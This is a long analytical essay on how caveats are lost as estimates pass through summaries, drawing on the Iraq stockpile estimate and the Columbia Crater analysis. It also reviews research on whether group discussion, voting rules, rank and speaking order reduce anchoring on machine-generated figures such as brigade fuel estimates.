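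The Committee's example is the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile. In the spring of 2002 analysts noticed a tanker truck at a site where the Iraqis were moving munitions. Iraq's chemical weapons programme had used such trucks for decontamination before 1991, so the analysts judged that the munitions might be chemical. They reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical weapons, it must have made some recently, and so its stockpile must have grown. The estimate put the stockpile at at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the past year.

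But a truck of that kind could also carry water in case of fire, which is a danger with conventional munitions too. The agencies gave the Committee no report from before the estimate corroborating that any of these movements involved chemical weapons.

The Committee doesn't put probabilities on the steps, but invented ones show how doubt accumulates. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the truck meant chemical munitions, a 70 per cent chance, if so, that Iraq had resumed production, and a 70 per cent chance, if both were true, that it had added hundreds of tons. An analyst could fairly write "probably" at each step, but the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. An analyst who sees only the second conclusion, "Iraq has probably resumed production", and takes it as settled will write "probably" again for the final claim, although this line of evidence gives it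 only about a one in three chance of being true.

The figures rose over the same period. In 1997 the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated a stockpile of 10 to 100 tons, including the chemicals needed to make the agents. In December 2001 it put the agents at 100 tons or less. By October 2002, the estimated range started at 100 tons, the upper limit of the earlier estimates.

Some of those who agreed to the new range had doubts about it. An analyst at the State Department thought the 500-ton figure was very poorly calculated, but he didn't add a dissenting footnote, partly because the text said "up to" 500. The Defense Intelligence Agency accepted the wording because it thought the caveats were sufficient. The qualifications therefore helped get the number into the estimate.

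Three days later, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper, whose key judgments officials had taken from the classified estimate. In the classified version, the agencies first admitted that they had little specific information on the stockpile, then gave a range for its size. The white paper left out the admission and replaced the range with "a few hundred metric tons".

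Some other qualifications were lost because of a style choice. The official in charge had asked the drafters to avoid the word "we", since he didn't know whose name would be on the paper. The drafters therefore removed "we judge" and "we assess", which turned judgments into statements of fact. The official told the Committee's staff that the heading "key judgments" made their status clear. But a 1998 white paper had expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently", almost without using "we". The Air Force, which had the main technical responsibility for assessing drones, thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, but the new paper also omitted this dissent.

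Even readers with access to the classified estimate could easily miss the doubts. A footnote in the body explained how the agencies had arrived at 500 tons, but the key judgments at the front did not refer to it. Another State Department analyst told the Committee's staff that many people read only the key judgments. In PBS's *Intelligence failures background report*, the CIA's John McLaughlin acknowledged that publishing the key judgments without enough caveats had been a significant error. He said the full text explained the uncertainties much better, but apparently not everyone had read it.

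Lost caveats explain only part of the failure. After the invasion, searchers found no such stockpile. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that analysts across the agencies had presumed Iraq had active weapons programmes and had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. The estimate listed Iraq's possession of chemical weapons among its high-confidence judgments. Several analysts told the committee's staff that more time would have improved the wording but would not have changed their main conclusions. Restoring every "we judge" would have described the analysts' beliefs more accurately but would not have corrected them.

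### How the Crater warning was softened

The conclusions about Iraq became firmer as they passed through the agencies. During the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, engineers and managers weakened a computer's warning. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

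The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that managers were reassured before anyone had analysed the damage. On the day after launch, Michael Stoner, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, emailed colleagues that the debris did not look big enough to be a serious threat and that the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge were extremely resilient. He used the phrase "most likely" three times. That afternoon, Bill Reeves, a recipient of the email, met a senior NASA manager and then phoned the engineering support room. In the log entry for his call, the toughness of the panels is listed as a main reason for low concern, but the phrase "most likely" does not appear. Someone reading the notes for the next shift would also have seen that if the debris was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem".

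Analysts at Boeing made their first damage assessment the following day. From the launch film they produced two estimates of the size of the foam debris, 20 × 20 × 2 inches and 20 × 16 × 6 inches, and calculated that it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second. These figures later proved very accurate. The analysts then used a computer model called Crater to estimate how deeply the debris would have penetrated the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Boeing's engineers normally used Crater for small debris, and it was based on tests with pieces of about three cubic inches. The larger estimate of the debris comes to 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times as much.

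Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted more damage in tests than occurred, and because it did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. A similar model for the carbon panels, calibrated with ice, predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the engineers' scenarios the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not break through because foam is less dense than ice.

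Engineers called Crater "conservative", meaning that its errors were on the safe side. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that tests had shown this only for small debris. That limit on the tool's reliability was lost when engineers described it simply as "conservative", and on that basis they reduced its prediction for a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests.

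On 24 January they presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the support room, and he summarised them for the managers in charge of the mission. By then, the prediction had changed from penetration to possible significant tile damage with no burn-through. McCormack did mention a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. The managers concluded that the shuttle was safe to land and that the damage could be repaired afterwards.

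Crater's warning about the tiles concerned the wrong part of the wing. According to the Board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, the fatal damage was to the leading edge, where the model based on ice had indicated a danger. The Board also judged NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating such damage. With debris of this size, nobody knew whether Crater's predictions would be too high or too low. This uncertainty was a strong reason to look at the wing, and NASA staff requested pictures of *Columbia* in orbit three times, but the managers ultimately declined to obtain any.

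Staff can therefore give a machine estimate too little weight as well as too much. Officers as wary of AI output as the 3rd Mobile Brigade's section chiefs could persuade themselves to dismiss a correct warning, especially an inconvenient one. The foam was inconvenient for NASA. The Board found that most of the concern about it in the shuttle programme was about the launch schedule, and the head of the mission's management team was also responsible for preparing the next launch.

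### When a summary can leave doubts out

Staffs have to summarise, because a commander who tried to read every drone report that reached the 3rd Mobile Brigade would have had no time to command. If every level rechecked the evidence, orders would arrive too late to be useful. Layering also lets analysts connect reports that mean little separately, which is why the Senate committee defended it.

What a summary can safely omit depends on the decision. If a convoy brings 120,000 gallons every day, the brigade will have enough fuel at either end of the tool's range, so the slide can leave the range out. If the next convoy won't arrive for four days, the slide should add that there is a one-in-four chance the fuel runs out first, and a higher chance if the brigade leaves the roads. One more line is enough for this, so the commander still doesn't have to look at a consumption table.

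Adding caveats to every figure would not work either. It would protect the staff from blame but would not tell the commander which figures to worry about. McCormack told the managers there was a lot of uncertainty, and this did not change their decision.

Doubt may be lost partly because of how people express it. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people tend to convey reliability in stock phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm quite sure". These phrases were about 40 per cent more similar to each other than statements of the claims were, which may make each one harder to recall. If so, officers might do better to state an important doubt as a claim. "If we leave the roads, the fuel lasts less than three days" is probably more likely to be repeated at the next briefing than "the fuel estimate is uncertain", though the experiments did not test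 this.

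## Whether discussion reduces anchoring: laboratory groups and juries

People in a meeting can ask where a number came from, which they cannot do with a slide. When the logistics officer reports five days of fuel, the operations officer can ask whether that accounts for cross-country driving, and someone who has seen the ground can object. A staff discussion could restore some of the information the summaries left out. But if everyone at the table has already seen the tool's estimate of 60,000 gallons, the discussion might leave the error unchanged or make it worse.

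Discussion reduces anchoring if groups that talk a question over have a lower anchoring index than people working alone. Few studies make exactly this comparison, and the best-known research on how juries arrive at numbers makes a different one.

### What happens if a group only averages

Suppose three officers each give the machine estimate a weight of w, and they settle on the average of their initial estimates after discussion. The machine estimate then has the same weight in the group's number, so if w is 0.5, the anchoring index is 0.5 for both a single officer and the group of three.

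As with the five matching reports, averaging reduces the officers' own errors but not the error they took from the machine. Suppose the tool gives 60,000 gallons, the brigade burns 100,000, and each officer's estimate is halfway between the tool's figure and the officer's own evidence, which is right on average with a standard deviation of 20,000. If the officers' own errors are independent, averaging three estimates reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only from about 22,400 gallons to 20,800.

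So a discussion that reduces anchoring has to do more than average. A member might know a fact that the others lacked, or show that one of the tool's assumptions is wrong, or the group might listen most to whoever was least affected by the number. The pull can also grow. If the machine estimate is still on the screen during the meeting, and the officers give it a further weight of a when they settle on a figure, then

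total weight on the machine estimate = a + (1 − a) × w

With a = 0.2 and w = 0.5, this is 0.6. The officers have counted the tool's estimate twice, once when forming their own views and again in the meeting.

### Facts, probabilities and prices

The most direct comparison of groups with individuals is Meub and Proeger's *Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2017). It reports that groups showed less anchoring than individuals on factual questions, though still some, and were as biased as individuals on probabilities and prices. According to the paper, earlier anchoring studies had found no reduction in groups, even on factual questions.

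A blog summary of the paper's first draft, *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), describes the design. The groups had three members, and there were 15 questions, five of each kind. The experimenters set the anchors using Jacowitz and Kahneman's method, based on the answers of people who had not seen an anchor. Participants earned between 5 and 15 euros, depending partly on their accuracy. Over all 15 questions, the anchoring index was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals.

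Those two figures are from the draft, which the researchers revised before publication, so they are only a rough guide. They are also slightly hard to reconcile with the result by type of question. If they are simple averages and groups had no advantage on ten of the questions, the index on the other five would have to be 0.54 lower for groups than for individuals to produce the overall difference of 0.18. Either people working alone were very strongly anchored on factual questions, or groups also did somewhat better on some of the other questions, by too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

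Averaging raw answers across such different questions would make little sense, so Meub and Proeger also used a common scale, which Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) describe in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*. Each answer becomes a percentile of the answers that people gave without an anchor, and the score is its distance from 50 in the direction of the anchor. Someone who sees a high anchor and gives an answer higher than 80 per cent of the unanchored ones scores 30. The maximum score under this definition is 50, but the average scores that Palombi and colleagues report for their own experiment on trust within groups are all higher.

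The experimenters also asked participants whether they had noticed an anchoring problem. People in groups answered much as individuals did, even though the groups had performed better on facts. Officers who have discussed a fuel figure may likewise have little idea how much it still depends on the tool.

Meub and Proeger explain the pattern by the kind of task. Psychologists call a task intellective if it has a correct answer that people can demonstrate to one another, and judgmental if it does not. In an intellective task, one person who knows the answer may be enough. If each person has a probability p of knowing it, then

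chance that at least one of n members knows = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 0.2 chance of finding the right answer, the chance that at least one member of a group finds it is 0.49 for three people and 0.89 for ten. This helps the group only if the others can recognise the right answer when they hear it. Someone who is excellent at judging what a house is worth can't prove it to two others, who will hear one more opinion.

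A fuel estimate contains both kinds of question. Suppose the tool multiplied 500 vehicles by 60 miles by 2 gallons a mile to get 60,000 gallons, but there are actually 600 vehicles and they will burn nearly 2.8 gallons a mile across country, so they will need about 100,000 gallons. The number of vehicles is a fact, and somebody in the room probably has the list. Correcting it raises the estimate to 72,000. The rate per mile depends on the ground, the drivers and how long the engines idle, and nobody can prove a figure for it in advance. If the Göttingen results carry over, discussion would tend to correct the vehicle count but not the rate, leaving the estimate about 28,000 gallons too low. The officers might also trust the rest of the estimate more after watching a colleague correct part of it.

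Unlike jurors or laboratory subjects, officers in a headquarters can phone a battalion that drove similar ground yesterday and ask how much fuel it used, so they can base part of their estimate on actual consumption. Whether they call depends on whether anyone doubts the fuel rate, and 2 gallons a mile may seem plausible.

### How the pull gets into a group

In *The anchoring-bias in groups*, De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu (2018) used three studies of group decision-making to test two ways an anchor might influence a group. It might shift what members favour before they start talking, so that the group bases its decision on anchored preferences. Or it might bias what members tell each other during the discussion. After seeing 60,000 gallons, for example, officers might mention the good road but not the mud. De Wilde and colleagues found evidence that anchors worked through early preferences,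 but none that they worked through biased exchange of information.

If so, an open and thorough discussion can still end in an anchored number. If the chief of staff asked whether everybody had said what they knew, the officers would truthfully say yes. They would have mentioned both the mud and the road, then settled on 80,000 because each of them had arrived with an estimate close to that.

The finding also bears on the dispute over what causes anchoring. Mussweiler and Strack argue that an anchor brings to mind evidence that fits it. One might then expect people to talk more about that evidence, but De Wilde and colleagues did not find this. Their result doesn't refute the account, because people could mention all the evidence and still give more weight to whatever fits the anchor.

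The groups that showed the bias were cooperative. Groups were less anchored when they were accountable for how they decided, or when their members were competitively motivated. Competition may reduce anchoring because people who want to come out ahead look for faults in each other's numbers, while people who want to get along accept them. A staff is supposed to cooperate, so it more closely resembles the cooperative groups. But its sections do compete for trucks and fuel, and an operations section that wants more of both has a motive to attack an estimate that is too low, though not one that is too high.

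These studies compare groups under different conditions. They show that anchoring survives discussion and that its strength depends on what the members are trying to do. They do not measure how much discussion reduces anchoring, because that would require a comparison with people working alone.

One theory predicts that groups should resist anchors because each member's preferred number acts as an additional anchor, and these numbers can outweigh the outside one they contradict. Palombi and colleagues trace this theory to work by Sniezek in 1992 and to Whyte and Sebenius's *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment* (1997). But they also cite Whyte and Sebenius for the idea that a group's anchoring is partly the sum of its members' individual biases, which gives much less reason to expect groups to resist anchors.

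Which of the two applies depends on whether the members' numbers are independent of the outside one. If three officers have seen the tool's estimate of 60,000 gallons and arrive with 75,000, 80,000 and 85,000, their numbers will keep the group from falling back to 60,000 but won't take it much beyond 80,000, because each already contains about half of the tool's error. An officer who had not seen the tool's estimate and came with 100,000 would offset more of that error. With two colleagues at 80,000, the average would be about 86,700.

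*Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* reports experiments in which people who saw both a low and a high anchor gave estimates between those of people who saw only the low one and people who saw only the high one, but the anchor they saw first had a disproportionate influence. In a staff that uses planning tools, the first number would often be the machine's.

People may also rely on the second number instead of the first. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* reports three controlled experiments in which people saw one anchor together with a second, moderate one. They relied more on the moderate anchor when the other was extreme. As a result, extreme anchors led to less extreme estimates than moderate anchors did, the reverse of the usual effect. In the fuel example, if the tool dropped a zero and gave 6,000 gallons, a colleague who said 90,000 would probably persuade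 the group. If the tool gave 60,000, which could be right, the same colleague would probably have less influence. Similarly, the pairs who estimated numbers of dots were more likely to leave a moderate error alone than a gross one. Neither of the two-anchor studies involved discussion, though, and unlike a bare anchor, a colleague's number can come with reasons.

### The same people before and after

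*The effects of group decisions and group-shifts*, an experiment published in *Social Behavior and Personality*, gave people a high or a low anchor and had them decide three times, first alone, then in a group and then alone again. Groups were susceptible to anchors in much the same way as individuals. But after discussion, people's choices were further from the anchor than their earlier ones, and they stayed there when people decided alone again.

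These results can both be true. Suppose that people would estimate 100,000 gallons without an anchor, 80,000 with an anchor of 60,000, and 120,000 with an anchor of 140,000. If discussion moves the two anchored estimates to 85,000 and 115,000, the group is still clearly anchored, but its anchoring index has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

It is less certain that talking caused the move. Everyone went through the same three stages, so everyone also had a second chance to think about the question. People who adjust too little the first time might adjust further the second time even without discussion. Comparing them with participants who made all three decisions alone would have settled this.

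Still, the lasting change would be useful to a staff, because officers go back to their sections after a meeting and update their running estimates there. If the discussion has moved them away from the machine's number, their updated estimates may reflect the improvement, though a discussion that moved them the wrong way could make those estimates worse.

### Groups that anchor as much but make fewer errors

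Staffs often have to choose a quantity to send forward before they know how much the units will need. Economists study this choice as the newsvendor problem. A seller orders newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, loses money on every unsold copy and loses a profit on every customer turned away. If all the costs are known, the best order is the one for which

chance that demand is no higher than the order = cost of being one short ÷ (cost of being one short + cost of having one left over)

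Suppose a brigade's fuel need is equally likely to be any amount from 60,000 to 140,000 gallons, and being a gallon short is three times as bad as having one too many. The best quantity to send is then the one with a 75% chance of covering the need, which is 120,000 gallons. An officer who starts from the average need of 100,000 and adjusts too little might send 110,000.

In *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions*, people decided how much stock to order before knowing demand, either alone or in groups of three, with several pieces of information that could serve as anchors. They tended to choose an anchor closer to the best answer rather than always starting from the average, which is encouraging for staffs that have more than one number. Groups were as inclined to anchor as individuals were, but they were less prone to error.

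Simple averaging would produce a result of this kind, because it reduces the scatter of the estimates but not their pull toward the anchor. Comparing each group with the average of three people who had never met would separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having three people.

The experiment also complicates Meub and Proeger's distinction between tasks. A newsvendor problem has a best answer that someone could work out and demonstrate, so groups should have anchored less on it, but they did not. Perhaps few participants knew how to find the answer. If each has a 2 per cent chance of knowing (p = 0.02), a group of three has only about a 6 per cent chance of including someone who does. Whether discussion reduces anchoring in a staff may depend on whether anyone present can demonstrate the answer, and a young logistics section working at night may have nobody who can.

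Foreign-policy research gives no more reason to expect groups to correct their members. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on biases that can make leaders more inclined to conflict. These included reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it), the tendency to see an opponent's actions as intentional, and the tendency to take greater risks when facing a loss. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Hierarchical groups did not differ significantly from groups of equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, with a slightly higher risk of dissension. The experiments did not test anchoring, and the biases they covered affect how people see an adversary, so the results don't show what happens to a fuel figure. They are still evidence against the general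 assumption that group discussion removes biases found in individuals.

### Mock juries and the severity shift

Juries are in some ways more like a staff than three students with a questionnaire are, because they have to agree on one number, take the task seriously and argue about evidence. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries of about six people each, with over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens in total. It compared each jury's verdict with the median of its members' individual judgments before deliberation.

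The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members favoured. If six jurors favoured $50,000, $80,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $900,000, the median would be $150,000, and a jury following this pattern would award more. The researchers call this a severity shift. They attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

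The study compared the same jurors before and after deliberation. It did not test anchoring, which would require varying the number they saw. The result can be mistaken for anchoring because the awards moved in one direction, but an upward shift would be away from a low anchor and towards a high one.

A severity shift can leave anchoring unchanged or magnify it, depending on whether deliberation adds a fixed amount to awards or multiplies them. Suppose that a lawyer asks some juries for $500,000 and others for $1.5 million, and that the jurors' median judgments before deliberation are $200,000 and $400,000. The anchoring index is 0.2. If deliberation adds $100,000 to both, the awards are $300,000 and $500,000, and the index is still 0.2. If deliberation doubles both, the awards are $400,000 and $800,000, and the index rises to 0.4. The jurors would then have amplified the effect of the lawyer's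 request merely by persuading each other to award more.

Sunstein and colleagues also found that deliberation made awards more erratic, with juries' awards even harder to predict than individual jurors' awards. Averaging would have had the opposite effect, so groups that argue about a number don't always split the difference as the three officers did. If deliberation tended to multiply awards, it would also have widened the differences between juries.

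The effect of deliberation also depended on the scale. When people rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A military staff uses both kinds of scale, since it may rate a risk as low, medium or high and estimate fuel in gallons. The same discussion might push those two judgments in different directions.

Something like the rhetorical asymmetry could exist in a headquarters. It is easier to argue for extra fuel than for less, because nobody wants to be the officer who left the tanks stranded, and the same goes for assuming a stronger enemy. Suppose that discussion adds 15,000 gallons to whatever the officers think beforehand:

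| Machine estimate | Officers' average before discussion | Estimate after discussion | Error if the brigade burns 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 80,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 too low |
| 140,000 | 120,000 | 135,000 | 35,000 too high |

Discussion almost eliminates the error in the 60,000-gallon case but increases it when the estimate is higher. The gap between the two final figures is still 40,000 gallons, so discussion has not reduced anchoring. A test of whether staff meetings reduce anchoring would therefore have to include machine estimates that are too high as well as ones that are too low. It would also have to check whether discussion pushes a staff's figures upward at all, since jurors don't pay the damages they award, while a brigade that asks for too much fuel has to find the trucks to carry it.

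### How real juries treat lawyers' numbers

In civil trials, the plaintiff's lawyer often asks the jury to award a specific sum, called an ad damnum. This request resembles an anchor because jurors hear it before they decide, and some may have no figure of their own. Seidman Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, examined 31 real cases, including what the jurors said while deliberating.

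The jurors often regarded the requests as irrelevant and even outrageous, and their verdicts reflected this. Requests for pain and suffering damages drew more negative reactions and had less influence than requests for damages based on more objective evidence, such as medical bills. Seidman Diamond and colleagues conclude that extreme requests may not have much undue influence.

Real cases involve real money and injuries, which is an advantage, but nobody can try the same case twice with a different request. Lawyers usually ask for more when their clients have worse injuries, and juries usually award more in those cases, so a link between request and award doesn't prove anchoring. Jurors can also be anchored by a request they scorn. A juror who was ready to award $600,000 might hear a request for $10 million, call it ridiculous, and award $1 million. The judges in Mussweiler and colleagues'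 review knew that a computer science student had made up the sentencing demand, and it still affected their sentences.

Even so, the difference between requests for medical costs and requests for pain matters for machine estimates. Jurors have reason to dispute a claim for pain, because they know the plaintiff's lawyer wants as much money as possible and no receipt supports the sum. A planning tool is not visibly on anyone's side, and its figure comes with vehicle counts, distances and consumption rates. To an officer, that figure will look more like a medical bill than a claim for pain, and requests for medical costs influenced jurors more.

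Some of that influence was surely justified, since a bill for $40,000 is good evidence that treatment cost $40,000. But a computed number looks equally objective whether its inputs are measurements or guesses. If a tool reports that an enemy battalion is at 62 per cent strength, an officer may trust the figure as much as the bill, although much of it could rest on a judgment about how many damaged vehicles the enemy has repaired. Colleagues would be more likely to ask why if an intelligence officer offered "perhaps 60 per cent" as a personal opinion.

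Officers may also hear less opposition to the number than jurors do. In a trial, the defence lawyer has a professional duty to attack the plaintiff's figure and may propose a much lower one. In a staff meeting, someone has to volunteer to challenge the number. The section chiefs of the 3rd Mobile Brigade did so when they caught wrong march times, but an officer could demonstrate those errors on a map, and groups in Göttingen also did best on errors of that kind.

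### The studies compared

| Study | Task | Comparison | Effect of discussion on the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meub and Proeger | 15 questions on facts, probabilities and prices | Groups of three and individuals | Reduced for facts, preserved for probabilities and prices |
| De Wilde and colleagues | Three studies of group decisions | Cooperative groups and accountable or competitive ones | Pull survived discussion, but was weaker in accountable or competitive groups |
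| *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts* | Decisions after a high or low anchor | The same people before, during and after discussion | Reduced, though groups were still anchored |
| *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions* | Order quantities | Groups of three and individuals | Preserved, with less error |
| Sunstein and colleagues | Awards by over 500 mock juries | Verdicts and jurors' earlier median judgments | Not tested; dollar awards rose |
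| Seidman Diamond and colleagues | Damages in 31 real cases | Requests with more and less objective grounding | Not isolated; jurors resisted requests for pain and suffering more |

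## How voting, rank, speaking order and shared records change the result

The same machine estimate can change a group's result by different amounts, depending on whether officers average their estimates, vote, or leave the decision to a commander who has listened to them. That may be one reason experiments comparing groups with individuals disagree. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed the evidence on 15 biases, though not anchoring, and found fewer than 30 studies that had examined both individuals and groups. Discussion increased the bias in some studies, reduced it in others and left it much the same in the rest. Neither the type of bias nor the type of task explained the differences, so Kerr and his colleagues looked at how groups combine their members' views.

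They used the psychologist J. H. Davis's social decision scheme, a table that lists every way a group's opinions could be split before discussion and gives the chance that each split leads to each decision. If researchers know how often individuals favour an answer, they can calculate how often groups will start from each split and use the table to predict the groups' decisions. Under a majority rule, for example, the answer with more supporters at the start always wins. Such rules describe real groups well on many tasks, especially where nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

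### Voting on whether the stock will last

Suppose the next fuel convoy is due in four days, and five officers have to say whether the brigade's stock will last until then. Without the tool, each would be equally likely to say yes or no. The tool's five days of supply is a high anchor, and it raises the chance that any one of them says yes to 70 per cent. If p is that chance, the officers form their views independently and the majority wins, then

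chance that the group says yes = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five yes votes. If each officer has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, the group says yes half the time. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the group says yes 83.7 per cent of the time. The anchor therefore raises each officer's chance of voting yes by 20 percentage points and the group's chance of saying yes by 33.7 points.

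If the officers were already fairly confident about the stock, and the same anchor raised each officer's chance of a yes from 75 to 95 per cent, the group's chance would rise from 89.6 to 99.9 per cent. The 20-point effect on each officer would shrink to about 10 points for the group.

Both results occur because a majority vote exaggerates whichever view is already more common. Kerr and colleagues give the example of the American presidential election between Clinton and Bush, in which a 6-point gap among voters became a 37-point gap in the electoral college. Near an even split, a small shift in opinion changes which side has the majority, but once most people agree, the same shift has little effect on the outcome. In their example of biased jurors, a 10-point bias grows in the jury if it moves convictions from 45 to 55 per cent, but shrinks if it moves them from 5 to 15 per cent. With a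 vote of five, the bias would become about 19 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Larger groups strengthen both tendencies. If 11 officers voted on the fuel, the two effects would be about 42 points and 3 points.

A group can be less anchored than an individual and still be wrong more often. If the stock will really last three days, the right answer is no. In the second case, an officer deciding alone would then be wrong 75 per cent of the time without the tool and 95 per cent with it, while the group would be wrong 89.6 per cent of the time without it and 99.9 per cent with it.

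The same arithmetic can make a group look wiser than it is. In a study by Kaplan and Miller, mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. The difference disappeared after juries of 12 deliberated for ten minutes. Kaplan argued that jurors talk mostly about evidence, which crowds out their irrelevant reactions. But the evidence was either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned one way, and Kerr and colleagues show that a majority process would then remove the difference even if no juror had set the lawyer's manners aside. If a staff gives the same answer whatever number the tool displayed, its officers may have recognized that the number was unreliable, or nearly all of them may have favored that answer before the discussion.

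A commander approves the plan, so staffs have little need for formal votes. But a chief of staff who asks the section heads whether they are content with the fuel, and goes with most of them, is applying a majority rule. One who holds back whenever anybody objects is requiring unanimity, and the effect of the anchor is then very different:

| How five officers decide | Each officer's chance of yes rises from 50 to 70% | Each officer's chance of yes rises from 75 to 95% |
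|---|---|---|
| One of them decides | 50 to 70% (20 points) | 75 to 95% (20 points) |
| Majority | 50 to 83.7% (33.7 points) | 89.6 to 99.9% (10.2 points) |
| All five must say yes | 3.1 to 16.8% (13.7 points) | 23.7 to 77.4% (53.6 points) |

If a decision must be unanimous, a single objector usually blocks it when the officers are evenly divided, with or without the tool. When the officers are fairly confident, at least one would usually still have doubts without the tool, but the anchor often removes that last objection, and the unanimity rule then no longer protects the staff.

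### When one answer has an advantage

In some groups a minority regularly wins. This helps the group if the minority can show that it is right, but people can also share a mistaken idea of what a good answer looks like. Kerr and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins on the conjunction error, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Planners make a closely related mistake when they overrate a plan in which several things have to go right. When two members of a four-person group had made the error individually, the group made it 69 per cent of the time. When only one member had made it, 58 per cent of the groups still did.

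A machine estimate might have a similar advantage. If officers regard a calculation as a better argument than an intuition about the terrain, one officer who cites the tool could outweigh two or three who think its figure looks low. This is speculation, but an observer could check how often the tool's figure prevails when only a minority supported it at the start.

Information can change how a group argues as well as what its members think beforehand. In an experiment by MacCoun with mock juries of four, a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and 18 among juries. All four evenly split juries with an attractive defendant acquitted, but only three of the ten with an unattractive defendant did. These numbers are too small to be reliable. If the pattern is real, jurors who favoured acquittal were less persuasive, or less persistent, when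 the defendant was unattractive. Officers who doubt a fuel figure could similarly give way sooner when arguing against a computed number than against a colleague's guess.

### Averages, medians and a decision by one person

So far the officers have answered yes or no. If they must agree on a quantity, and the tool has shifted all their estimates by the same amount, the rule for combining their answers makes little difference. If each officer has moved halfway from 100,000 gallons to the tool's 60,000, as in the earlier examples, the average, the median and any one officer's choice are all 80,000. Kerr and colleagues note that a majority process need not magnify a bias on a continuous scale if the bias shifts everyone's answers equally.

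The average and the median give different results when the tool has influenced only some of the officers. Suppose that two of the five have seen its figure and say 80,000, while the other three say 100,000. The average is 92,000 and the median is 100,000. If three have seen it, the average falls to 88,000 and the median to 80,000. The median therefore works like a majority vote. The tool's figure doesn't change it when only a minority have adopted that figure, but once a majority have, the estimates of the officers who stayed independent no longer affect it.

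If one person decides, the group is exactly as anchored as that person. A group that adopted the view of a member picked at random would on average be as biased as individuals are, which is why the first row of the table shows 20 points in both columns. But nobody picks a commander at random, and officers of different ranks may differ in how much they trust the tool. More generally, if each officer's influence is a share of the final number and the shares add up to 1, then

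group's weight on the machine estimate = sum over officers of (influence × weight on the estimate)

Suppose a commander has 0.6 of the influence and four staff officers have 0.1 each, and the staff officers all give the tool a weight of 0.5. If the commander gives it 0.9, the group's weight is 0.74. If the commander gives it 0.1, the group's weight is 0.26. If all five had equal influence, the group's weight would be 0.58 with the trusting commander and 0.42 with the sceptical one. On this arithmetic, rank makes the result depend more on one person's attitude, but doesn't itself push the staff towards or away from the machine estimate.

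### Groups that trust one member

One experiment appears to show that a dominant member makes anchoring worse. Palombi and colleagues surveyed 264 students about which fellow students' competence they trusted, and used the answers to form 31 groups of four. In ten groups everyone trusted the same person and no one else, in ten all the members trusted each other, and in 11 no one trusted anyone else. The remaining 140 students worked alone. Everyone had nine minutes to estimate six amounts, such as the price paid for Munch's painting *The Scream*, after seeing a high or a low anchor for each.

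Groups centred on one trusted person scored 59.1 on the researchers' anchoring index, against 51.0 for individuals. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference existed, was 0.075, so the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. There were also only ten centred groups, which is a very small sample. Groups whose members all trusted each other scored 51.7, about the same as individuals, and those with no trust scored 54.3. Every significant difference, whether between kinds of group or between groups and individuals, was under low anchors.

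The scores have a more serious problem. They appear to be plain averages of the percentiles under low and high anchors, but the paper's definition is based on distance from the 50th percentile. An average would not measure anchoring, because a group that always answered at the 70th percentile would score 70 even though the anchors had no effect on it. Under low anchors, set at the 15th percentile, centred groups' answers averaged around the 40th percentile and individuals' around the 28th, so individuals were closer to the anchor. Applying the paper's definition to its published percentiles gives scores of about 18 for centred groups and about 23 for individuals, which reverses the finding.

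Unless something else explains the scores, the experiment is not evidence that a trusted leader increases anchoring, and it may be weak evidence of the opposite. It also studied trust between students rather than authority. Members of the centred groups listened to one person because they thought that person was competent, whereas officers have to follow a commander whether or not they think the commander is competent.

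### Who speaks first

Even in a group of equals, one person can have more influence than the rest by speaking first. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group that has to agree on a number. Members take turns announcing their current estimates, and after each announcement the others revise theirs. Members who consider each other equally reliable move halfway to the number they have just heard. The rounds continue until the group agrees.

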